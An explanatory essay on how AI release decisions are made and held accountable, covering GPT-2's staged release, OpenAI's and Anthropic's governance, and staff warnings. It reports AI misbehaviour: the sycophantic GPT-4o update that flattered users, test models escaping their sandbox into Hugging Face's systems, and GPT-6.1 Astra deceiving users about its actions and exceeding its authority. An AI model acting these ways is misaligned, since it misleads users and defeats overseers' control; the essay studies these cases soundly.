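# Public Accountability for Decisions to Release AI Models

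## What a release decision is and what accountability for it means

A release decision determines whether a developer makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available, when, to whom and in what form. Withholding a finished model and withdrawing one that people already use are also release decisions. A model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the software can perform a task such as continuing a text or labeling a picture.

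For a long time, hardly anyone treated releasing an AI model as a decision. AI researchers published a paper and put the software online because their colleagues expected it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field between 2019 and 2021. It likens this arrangement to "diplomatic immunity" because researchers passed AI systems around the world as scientific knowledge, and nobody inspected them as machinery. Today a few people inside AI companies, and recently inside governments, make these decisions deliberately, and far more people live with the results. Accountability for release decisions concerns what those few owe everyone else and what happens to them if they fail to provide it.

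### Forms of release

Developers choose among five main forms, and often take one model through several of them.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | All further use, at any time |
| Limited partners | Chosen outsiders, usually under contract | Access through the developer's computers; copies of the weights only if partners keep their word |
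| Paid access | Customers who send requests to the developer's computers | Further use, for one customer or for all |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Further use, at the price of cutting off many people who rely on it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing that others have already copied |

In a staged release, the developer moves through these forms step by step, adding users or releasing more capable versions and watching the effects as it goes.

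Most of the right-hand column follows from where the model's weights are stored. OpenAI offered GPT-3, its 2020 language model, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back without holding a copy of the model. Shevlane writes that OpenAI could scan the inputs and outputs, vet companies that wanted to build products on GPT-3, and shut out anyone who broke its rules. GPT-2, the predecessor, could be downloaded, so OpenAI could only attach a licence asking people to use it responsibly. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that licence.

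People can also modify a model after downloading it. Salesforce researchers, quoted by Shevlane, estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while adapting BERT, an earlier Google model, to a reading-comprehension dataset cost $3. Anyone with a copy of a model can therefore cheaply adapt it to uses its developer never considered. OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, in stages because its staff were unsure how people might misuse it. The staff were thinking of surveillance, but users went on to steer image generators with it, a use that had not been high on the staff's list.

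Whether a company can withdraw a model after release matters a good deal for accountability. If a court or regulator with the necessary powers concludes that a company should not have offered a model through an API, it can order the company to cut off access. This stops further use, although it does not undo what users have already done or prevent a rival from building something similar. After an open-weight release, the court or regulator can punish the company, but the copies remain, so scrutiny has to come before the release to affect the outcome.

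### The public space and the empowered space

The empowered actor is the person or body with the final say on whether to release a model. This may be a chief executive, a board or a government, depending on the company's chain of command and the country's law. Internal reviewers are employees or committees of the developer who assess the model's risks before release. Outside evaluators do similar work but are not part of the company, and they usually need its permission for access. The public is the people whom a release affects or concerns and who have no formal part in it. A forum is a body to which the empowered actor must explain itself, such as a regulator, court, parliament or, for a chief executive, the company's own board.

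John Dryzek, a theorist of deliberative democracy, describes a deliberative system with two main parts. In the public space, people argue freely about matters of common concern, whether in the press, in campaigns or online. In the empowered space, an institution makes the decisions that count. Transmission carries claims from the public space to the empowered space. Accountability runs the other way, since those who decide must answer to people in the public space for what they did.

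Dryzek, Bowman and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Global Governance* that a collective decision is legitimate when the people subject to it or affected by it have the right, capacity and opportunity to take part in deliberation that has consequences for its content. They had in mind the United Nations and the World Bank, which no electorate can vote out, but they also count private institutions such as the Forest Stewardship Council among the "global governors" who owe explanations. An AI company fits this description fairly well, but not perfectly. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for others to follow, whereas a company that releases a model makes no rules for the public and can say it is merely selling a product. The case for treating the company as an empowered space therefore has to rest on the people it affects, and with a general-purpose model it is hard to say who falls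 outside that group.

Transmission can fail even when people have plenty of chances to speak. Dryzek and colleagues observe that people in international bodies often speak with no assurance that anyone listens, and participation becomes a performance with little effect on decisions. They also cite an experiment by Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, who found that people accept a decision more readily when the decision-makers clearly listen and explain. Dryzek and colleagues count this in favour of deliberation, but it also suggests that a company could win acceptance by listening attentively and then doing what it had already planned.

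Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler, who study corporate communication at BI Norwegian Business School, have adapted the deliberative approach to AI companies. They start from the difficulty outsiders have in judging AI systems, which are opaque for three reasons. Companies sometimes keep their methods secret for strategic reasons, such as staying ahead of competitors or evading regulation. Lay people lack the training that experts have. And even developers cannot always trace why a system behaves as it does or foresee its effects.

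Buhmann and Fieseler argue that no single venue can be open to everyone affected while also keeping discussion well informed and free, so they divide the work. Experts, including company staff, judge technical questions in closed committees. The wider public judges moral questions, largely from experience of systems in use. "AI mini-publics", such as citizen panels and think tanks, connect the two groups by explaining expert findings to lay people, bringing new concerns back to the experts and attracting press attention. Buhmann and Fieseler would keep the industry out of the mini-publics wherever possible. They also adopt the political theorist Alfred Moore's proposal that when an expert committee votes, the dissenters should confirm that their objections got a proper hearing. This gives outsiders some reason to trust a discussion they could not follow.

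A release decision is hard to place in this scheme, because expert judgement carries most weight during development, public judgement carries most weight once people use the system, and release comes exactly between the two. Buhmann and Fieseler themselves consider a more serious objection, that a company may find dialogue easier than changing its conduct. They answer that a merely ceremonial commitment is often an early stage on the way to a real one. That may be so, but it is a hope about how companies develop. In their model the public puts pressure on a company by withdrawing its acceptance, but this hurts only a company that needs the acceptance, and nothing obliges a developer to delay a launch because a citizen panel objects.

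### Accountability in three steps

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to inform the forum and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that hears a good justification need not punish anyone.

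Dryzek and colleagues put less weight on the last step. They agree that accountability usually includes a power to sanction, but argue that it can work without punishment, because people who must explain themselves in terms their audience will accept may reflect and learn. They still criticise one-way explanation. They would describe the UN Security Council's monthly "dialogues" with civil society organisations as briefings, because nobody there engages in real questioning and answering. Bovens's test seems better for AI companies, because a developer can gain a great deal from a launch and outsiders can observe a sanction far more easily than reflection.

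The definition also distinguishes accountability from transparency, influence, consultation and voluntary restraint. A company that publishes its test results is transparent, but it may still refuse to answer questions about them. An investor or large customer who gets a launch postponed has influence, but the company may not have explained its decisions to anyone. A company that consults people gathers their opinions but remains free to ignore them. Holding back a dangerous model out of conscience is voluntary restraint, which may be admirable, but the company can change its mind without anyone's permission.

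### The staged release of GPT-2

All four appeared in 2019, in the first release decision the field argued over at length. GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent passages on almost any subject, true or not. On 14 February, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of malicious use. Researchers got a version with 117 million parameters. OpenAI called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

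In an interview with Shevlane, a senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, said that nearly all release decisions there grew out of many staff members trying out a new system. With GPT-2, staff became worried. Colleagues told Cameron "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the US elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while sitting in an airport and was startled by how good it was. Cameron and another member of the policy team said the decision was also symbolic. They wanted the habit of publishing everything to change before models became dangerous enough for it to matter. They were also in a hurry, because in January Google researchers had listed the generation of "realistic, long articles" among the exciting applications of a related system, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject first. In this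 account, nobody outside the company had a formal part in the decision.

The objections came mostly from AI researchers, and their reasons differed. Some thought GPT-2 was too small an advance to be dangerous. Others thought withholding it was futile because it was so easy to copy, or suspected a publicity stunt because journalists had tried the model before other scientists could. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the research group fast.ai a day after the announcement, set out a case for release without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The most substantial complaint came from Rowan Zellers, lead author of a rival model called Grover. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing, because researchers needed to study such models to build defences against them.

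In May, after the objections, OpenAI released a larger version, described its policy as staged release and offered partnerships to outside researchers. Shevlane does not trace the partnerships to the objections, which they met only in part. OpenAI had to approve each project, and by August it had named four partner groups. Zellers recalled being offered access to a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights, which was useless for his purpose, so his team built its own. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August when a 774-million-parameter version was already out, OpenAI promised that partners' findings would "factor into" later decisions and that evidence of misuse could still change its plan to release the full model. OpenAI therefore chose most of the people who gathered evidence for its own decision. Inside OpenAI, a colleague had alarmed Cameron in April by pointing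 out that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to decide well.

Rebuilding the model achieved more than arguing about its release. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 model using free computing from Google, worth about $43,000 by his estimate, and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. By the next day OpenAI's head of policy had called him, which shifted his view somewhat. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on the safety of far more advanced AI, then persuaded him that a norm of caution was worth protecting. He did not publish his model, which turned out to be weaker than he had thought. Two graduate students at Brown University put a close equivalent of GPT-2 online in August, and Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model, in September.

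OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Its public reasons, which Subbu Vincent quotes in *Open Source AI*, were that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and that determined people could copy such models anyway. Cameron conceded to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimated that the policy had kept a model of that strength out of malicious hands for four to seven months, with help from companies such as Hugging Face and AI21, which held back their own versions, although AI21 disagreed about the risk.

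The Salesforce release is the clearest case of consultation without accountability. Salesforce's researchers wrote that they had sought review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and that its processes took in values "from across society". Shevlane found that only the Partnership's staff had taken part. They supplied a list of questions but made no recommendation. Salesforce answered the questions privately and kept the answers confidential. Shevlane writes that society was "an object within these discussions, rather than a contributor".

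OpenAI did better than that on Bovens's first step. It gave reasons in February, reported again in August and published a longer review in November, though it had no duty to do so. Outsiders still had to take much of what it said about the largest model on trust. On the second step, many people asked the company questions, but it was not obliged to answer them. The nearest thing to a forum was the research community, whose formal instrument is peer review. Reviewers judge whether a paper is good science and have no say over what its authors release.

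Consequences are harder to assess. OpenAI's staff expected hostility and got it, and on a generous reading of Bovens, a damaged reputation counts as a consequence. But the company was criticized for withholding the model, and the copies also made withholding it pointless. People who stood to lose from machine-written propaganda had no comparable means of pressing for a longer delay. The copying left OpenAI with little to decide, but it wasn't a sanction in Bovens's sense, because nobody had heard the company's justification and judged it inadequate on the public's behalf.

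In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. But he doubted that the field could regulate itself, because he expected that some organisation would eventually do whatever was profitable and legal. He wanted laws passed in advance, and formal accountability structures for companies that cause harm by releasing AI negligently or maliciously.

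## Who can approve or stop a release inside a company

In 2019 OpenAI's staff decided among themselves how to handle the release of GPT-2. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since set up bodies that can in principle overrule the chief executive on a release. At OpenAI this is a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic it is the board of directors, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. The value of such a veto depends on what its holders can see, who can remove them and whether they have ever used it.

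| Who can stop a release | What they see | Who can remove them | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Advice from internal reviewers | The company's board | Decides on releases, in person or through a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its chair gets what the company's board gets | The nonprofit's board | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
| Anthropic's board | Not public | The trust for four seats, shareholders for three | None known |
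| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, through the directors it elects | Advance notice of some major actions; the rest is not public | The trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors | None known |

### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group then makes a recommendation, but according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The reviewers therefore have no veto, and if Altman overrules them, the release goes ahead unless somebody above him objects.

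At OpenAI, a committee of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, can stop a release. In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The foundation holds 26 percent of the shares, but its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the change on the terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms.

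Paragraph 11 matters most for releases. It lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that stays below the thresholds can pass, but the committee may still hold it back, perhaps for a reason nobody foresaw when OpenAI wrote the thresholds.

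Paragraph 9 provides for a contract between OpenAI's nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read literally, this means the committee must agree beforehand, which is stronger than a right to object. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general but had not published it by September 2026, so outsiders cannot tell which actions count as safety and security matters, or whether every release does.

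On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. This rule is strict for a business, but it still leaves directors plenty of discretion. A director who sincerely believes that people gain from having powerful models early can vote for a quick launch that will also make money, on the grounds that it serves the mission.

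### What the committee sees and how it has used its veto

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board, not the company's, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information that the company's board regularly receives, and anything else it receives about safety and security. What he learns this way still depends on what management tells the board.

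Much can happen below the level of the committee. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The committee oversees model development as well as release, so the matter fell within its remit. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

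The committee has used its power over releases, however. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also caused a delay. He reported no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is valuable evidence because he gave it under oath and it concerns actual models. But it is thin, since neither the reasons for the two delays nor their timing is public. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that mattered little to the company.

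### How independent the committee is

The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and nothing in the memorandum stops that board from replacing Kolter as chair. When Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman, whom the committee can overrule, is a member of both boards.

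The attorneys general had anticipated this problem. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter are still a minority of the nonprofit's directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

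The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Under paragraph 13, the company must supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two sides disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors are partly to blame, because they could require the company to provide it. They may not think the committee needs staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

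Not For Private Gain also points out that the Preparedness Framework, last updated by OpenAI in April 2025, predates the restructuring and does not reflect the committee's power under the memorandum. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. If a company has a good rule in one document but an old procedure in another, its staff are more likely to follow the procedure.

Even the critics prefer this arrangement to OpenAI's first proposal. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a "substantial improvement", chiefly because the directors must put the mission first on safety and the nonprofit can halt a release. Aprill similarly told Stokel-Walker that earlier plans would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Stanford Law School professor Robert Bartlett expected the committee to have a "pretty active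 role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The memorandum also makes OpenAI answerable to an outside body, the attorney general's office. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Members of the nonprofit's board make themselves available to the office twice a year, and senior company staff do so every quarter. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum for how OpenAI governs itself, but less clearly for any particular release. OpenAI must notify the office before materially changing the committee's powers, but the memorandum does not require it to report when the committee stops a release or allows one.

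### Anthropic's trust and its founders

According to Anthropic's public documents, control over a release comes indirectly, from control over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

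Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, whereas OpenAI's must disregard them. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model therefore seems to have stronger legal grounds at OpenAI. However, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

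Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Neil Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*).

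Anthropic's founders helped choose the Trust's first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called it "a gamble of sorts" to let so much depend on the character of five people. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worries that the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. A wise, honest trustee who is rich enough not to care about Anthropic's share price may still not know whether a set of test results should stop a launch.

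The prospectus gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. To stop a release that he wanted, the trustees would first have to learn about it and agree that it was too dangerous. They would then have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace any who refused. Those directors would have to outvote the other three and order Amodei to wait. This could easily take longer than a launch. The trustees might also understandably hesitate to use their power over who governs the company to settle a question about one model.

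The Trust's directors have not always held a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October 2026, described the board before the share sale. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's four directors, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. This left three directors from the Trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split along those lines over whether to overrule his decision on a release, he would have had the deciding vote.

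Outsiders also don't know everything the Trust can do. It gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but the agreement that governs it was not public when loops wrote. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The Trust may therefore have more control over releases than the board elections suggest. Either way, the secrecy is a problem for public accountability, because outsiders who don't know what powers the trustees have can't blame them for failing to use those powers.

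Through their own company, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven make a majority.

The case for this arrangement is that investors who want faster launches cannot outvote the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, describes it as insulation from investor pressure so that Anthropic can pursue what it believes is best for humanity. But the founders are themselves large investors. Their special share pays nothing, yet in September 2026 each of them also had more than 240 million ordinary shares, counting some options. They also have business reasons to hurry,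 since Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. Founder control protects founders who want to rush a release as much as those who want to be cautious.

Until most of Anthropic's founders have left, they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, thezvi writes. The founders' special share will then lapse and, on thezvi's reading, the Trust will run the company. Employees will get a special class of shares for votes on limited matters, and the number each person holds will depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

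### Who approves an Anthropic model

These rules govern who elects whom, but Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful, possibly dangerous model. Asked whether such a decision has to go to the board, Frazier said, "I don’t think I’ve seen any explicit mandate".

This is weak evidence, because a prospectus informs investors about shares and would not normally describe a release procedure. Still, without such a mandate, the usual division of labor in an American company applies. Management runs the business and the board can step in, so Amodei and his colleagues decide on releases unless the board intervenes. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the Trust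 fills both of their seats, so they could pass a warning from management to the trustees who elect them.

Anthropic's managers have shown restraint voluntarily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a reply to a critic in which Amodei counted the delay of the company's Mythos model among the choices that had cost it something. Thezvi agrees that those choices were expensive. But the same critic complains that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. A conscientious chief executive makes a veto less necessary for now, but the Trust exists in case Anthropic has a different chief executive or the present one is wrong.

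Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have more conventional chains of command. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds most of its votes, and Elon Musk controls xAI. A Meta director who tried to block a launch Zuckerberg wanted would depend on him for re-election, whereas a director chosen by Anthropic's Trust can oppose Amodei without needing his vote to keep the seat.

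### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, although Stokel-Walker notes that people still disagree about the cause. The dispute was not about a release, so it doesn't prove that a board is unable to stop a dangerous model. But it does show that a legal right to remove a chief executive gives a board little power when the staff and the investors want him back. The directors had also told the public very little, so people outside the company had no particular reason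 to take their side. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive probably has to justify itself to more people than the law requires.

Vetoing a single release is much easier than dismissing a chief executive. Kolter's committee at OpenAI obtained two delays without dismissing anyone, and employees who would revolt over the loss of their chief executive may well accept a late launch. In this respect OpenAI's present structure looks better than Anthropic's, because the Trust's best-documented power is to change Anthropic's directors, whose last resort against a defiant chief executive is to dismiss him.

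Anthropic has also given formal votes to some of the people likely to defend a dismissed chief executive. Its employees can join the founders and, if thezvi is right, overrule the Trust by voting, rather than having to revolt to get their way as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. This has some merit, because five trustees can make a terrible mistake and an orderly vote is a better remedy than a mass walkout. But it leaves the Trust weakest when the founders and staff are all eager to release a model and only the trustees are not, which is when outsiders would most want it to be strong.

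## How warnings from staff travel, inside the company and out of it

The people who can veto a release seldom test the model themselves. They rely on employees who have tested it, and on whatever those employees' managers pass on. At OpenAI, a warning can start as a bad test result or as a tester's feeling that something is wrong. Somebody summarises it with the other results, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate decides. If the warning doesn't reach them, the employee who raised it can go to a regulator or a journalist, usually at some risk to their career.

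### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI described its checks on new versions of ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests measured how well a model did at mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests came next, and finally an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

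Only some of these checks could stop a launch, and the safety tests among them dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating made-up facts) and deception, but it used these results more to track progress than to block a launch. If an employee had found that a new model deceived people more than the last one, there would have been no rule for counting that result against the launch.

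Testers also need time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If testers don't have time to run a test properly, it produces no warning, and an executive reading the summary may not be able to distinguish that from a good result.

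The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI's checks produce hundreds of signals before a release, so one tester's unease is easy to overlook in the summary. Models often behave strangely during development, and testers start to wonder whether they are imagining the problem. Some will probably tone down their own warnings before a manager can.

The advisory group's recommendation then depends largely on whether staff must prove that a model is dangerous or the company must prove that it is safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised this issue in March 2025, when he accused the company of "rewriting history" about the launch of GPT-2. He thought a new OpenAI post on safety biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a tester's plausible but unproven worry could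 never delay a release, though it might if the company had to show that the model was safe. The Preparedness Framework's test is whether safeguards are sufficient, and two reviewers can interpret "sufficient" in these opposite ways without either breaking a rule.

The executive who decides also hears from colleagues who want to launch. Altman has said that commercial interests would not override a decision to slow down for safety. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him telling Fortune that he would be happy to stand up in front of investors and apologise for a decision "extremely against your financial interest right now". He may well mean it, but he was imagining a momentous choice for the good of humanity. Most warnings concern a moderate doubt about one version of one product a few days before its launch, and a doubt of that size is much easier to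 ignore.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched the reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company published its account of what happened on 2 May.

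The cause lay in training, where a model gets scores for its answers and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. The scores come from several sources, called reward signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

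Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

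OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite good test results, because of what it called the "subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and a week later it described that decision as "the wrong call".

So the warning reached the people who made the decision, but they gave it too little weight. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. He is right, although the decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. The testers could not say what was wrong, and a company would release very little if it stopped a launch whenever someone felt uneasy.

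The A/B test deserves more of the blame. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, and they were also one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please its users would do well on such a test for that reason, so the good result was poor evidence against the testers, who suspected a fault in how the model dealt with people. OpenAI conceded only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

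OpenAI was frank to publish any of this, because outsiders would probably not otherwise have learned that testers had been uneasy. But "we decided" leaves out who decided, how many testers objected and whether any of them asked for a delay. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, a brief that treats the update as premature, collects public remarks by individual employees. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both remarks explain how the model behaved, but neither identifies who approved the launch.

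OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates together with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This gave the testers' judgement a place in the formal decision, although nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

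### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, partly because the new model deceived its users. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Both models were built as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can use a person's accounts and files. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, so users had good reason to care whether such an agent respected its limits. At the launch, the research vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters that OpenAI had taken a lot of care "to teach Astra to stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

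OpenAI had planned to put the successor into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement printed in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

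The Journal's report, which thezvi quotes in part, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. But it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off. Developers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are there because somebody wants the agent to stop.

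The Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to concerns from OpenAI's researchers, and the Journal wrote that they had raised these during internal testing. It is unclear how the concerns reached whoever decided on the delay, because the news reports attribute the decision only to OpenAI. Jain explained the decision, and Altman defended it on CNBC. Altman or his delegate most likely made it, but the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could also have asked for the delay. Kolter's testimony mentioned two such requests, but both came too early to be this one.

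The evidence is almost as unclear. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on tests of alignment, or how far a model does what people want. In October Altman declined to give the specific measures, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of an interview with POLITICO. He said each new model had to be more intelligent, more reliable and better at respecting limits than the last. He also said that he had given the current models access to his email, messages and work documents, and that he would not offer users a model unless he was sure it would stay within its authority. These criteria are sensible, but they don't show outsiders how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed. OpenAI describes its safety tests in a system card when it launches a major model, so the public may know less about a model the company found too risky than about one it considered safe enough.

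It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI lost by listening to its researchers. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came a day before the company's conference for software developers and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He doubted the theory that it was a publicity stunt, because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

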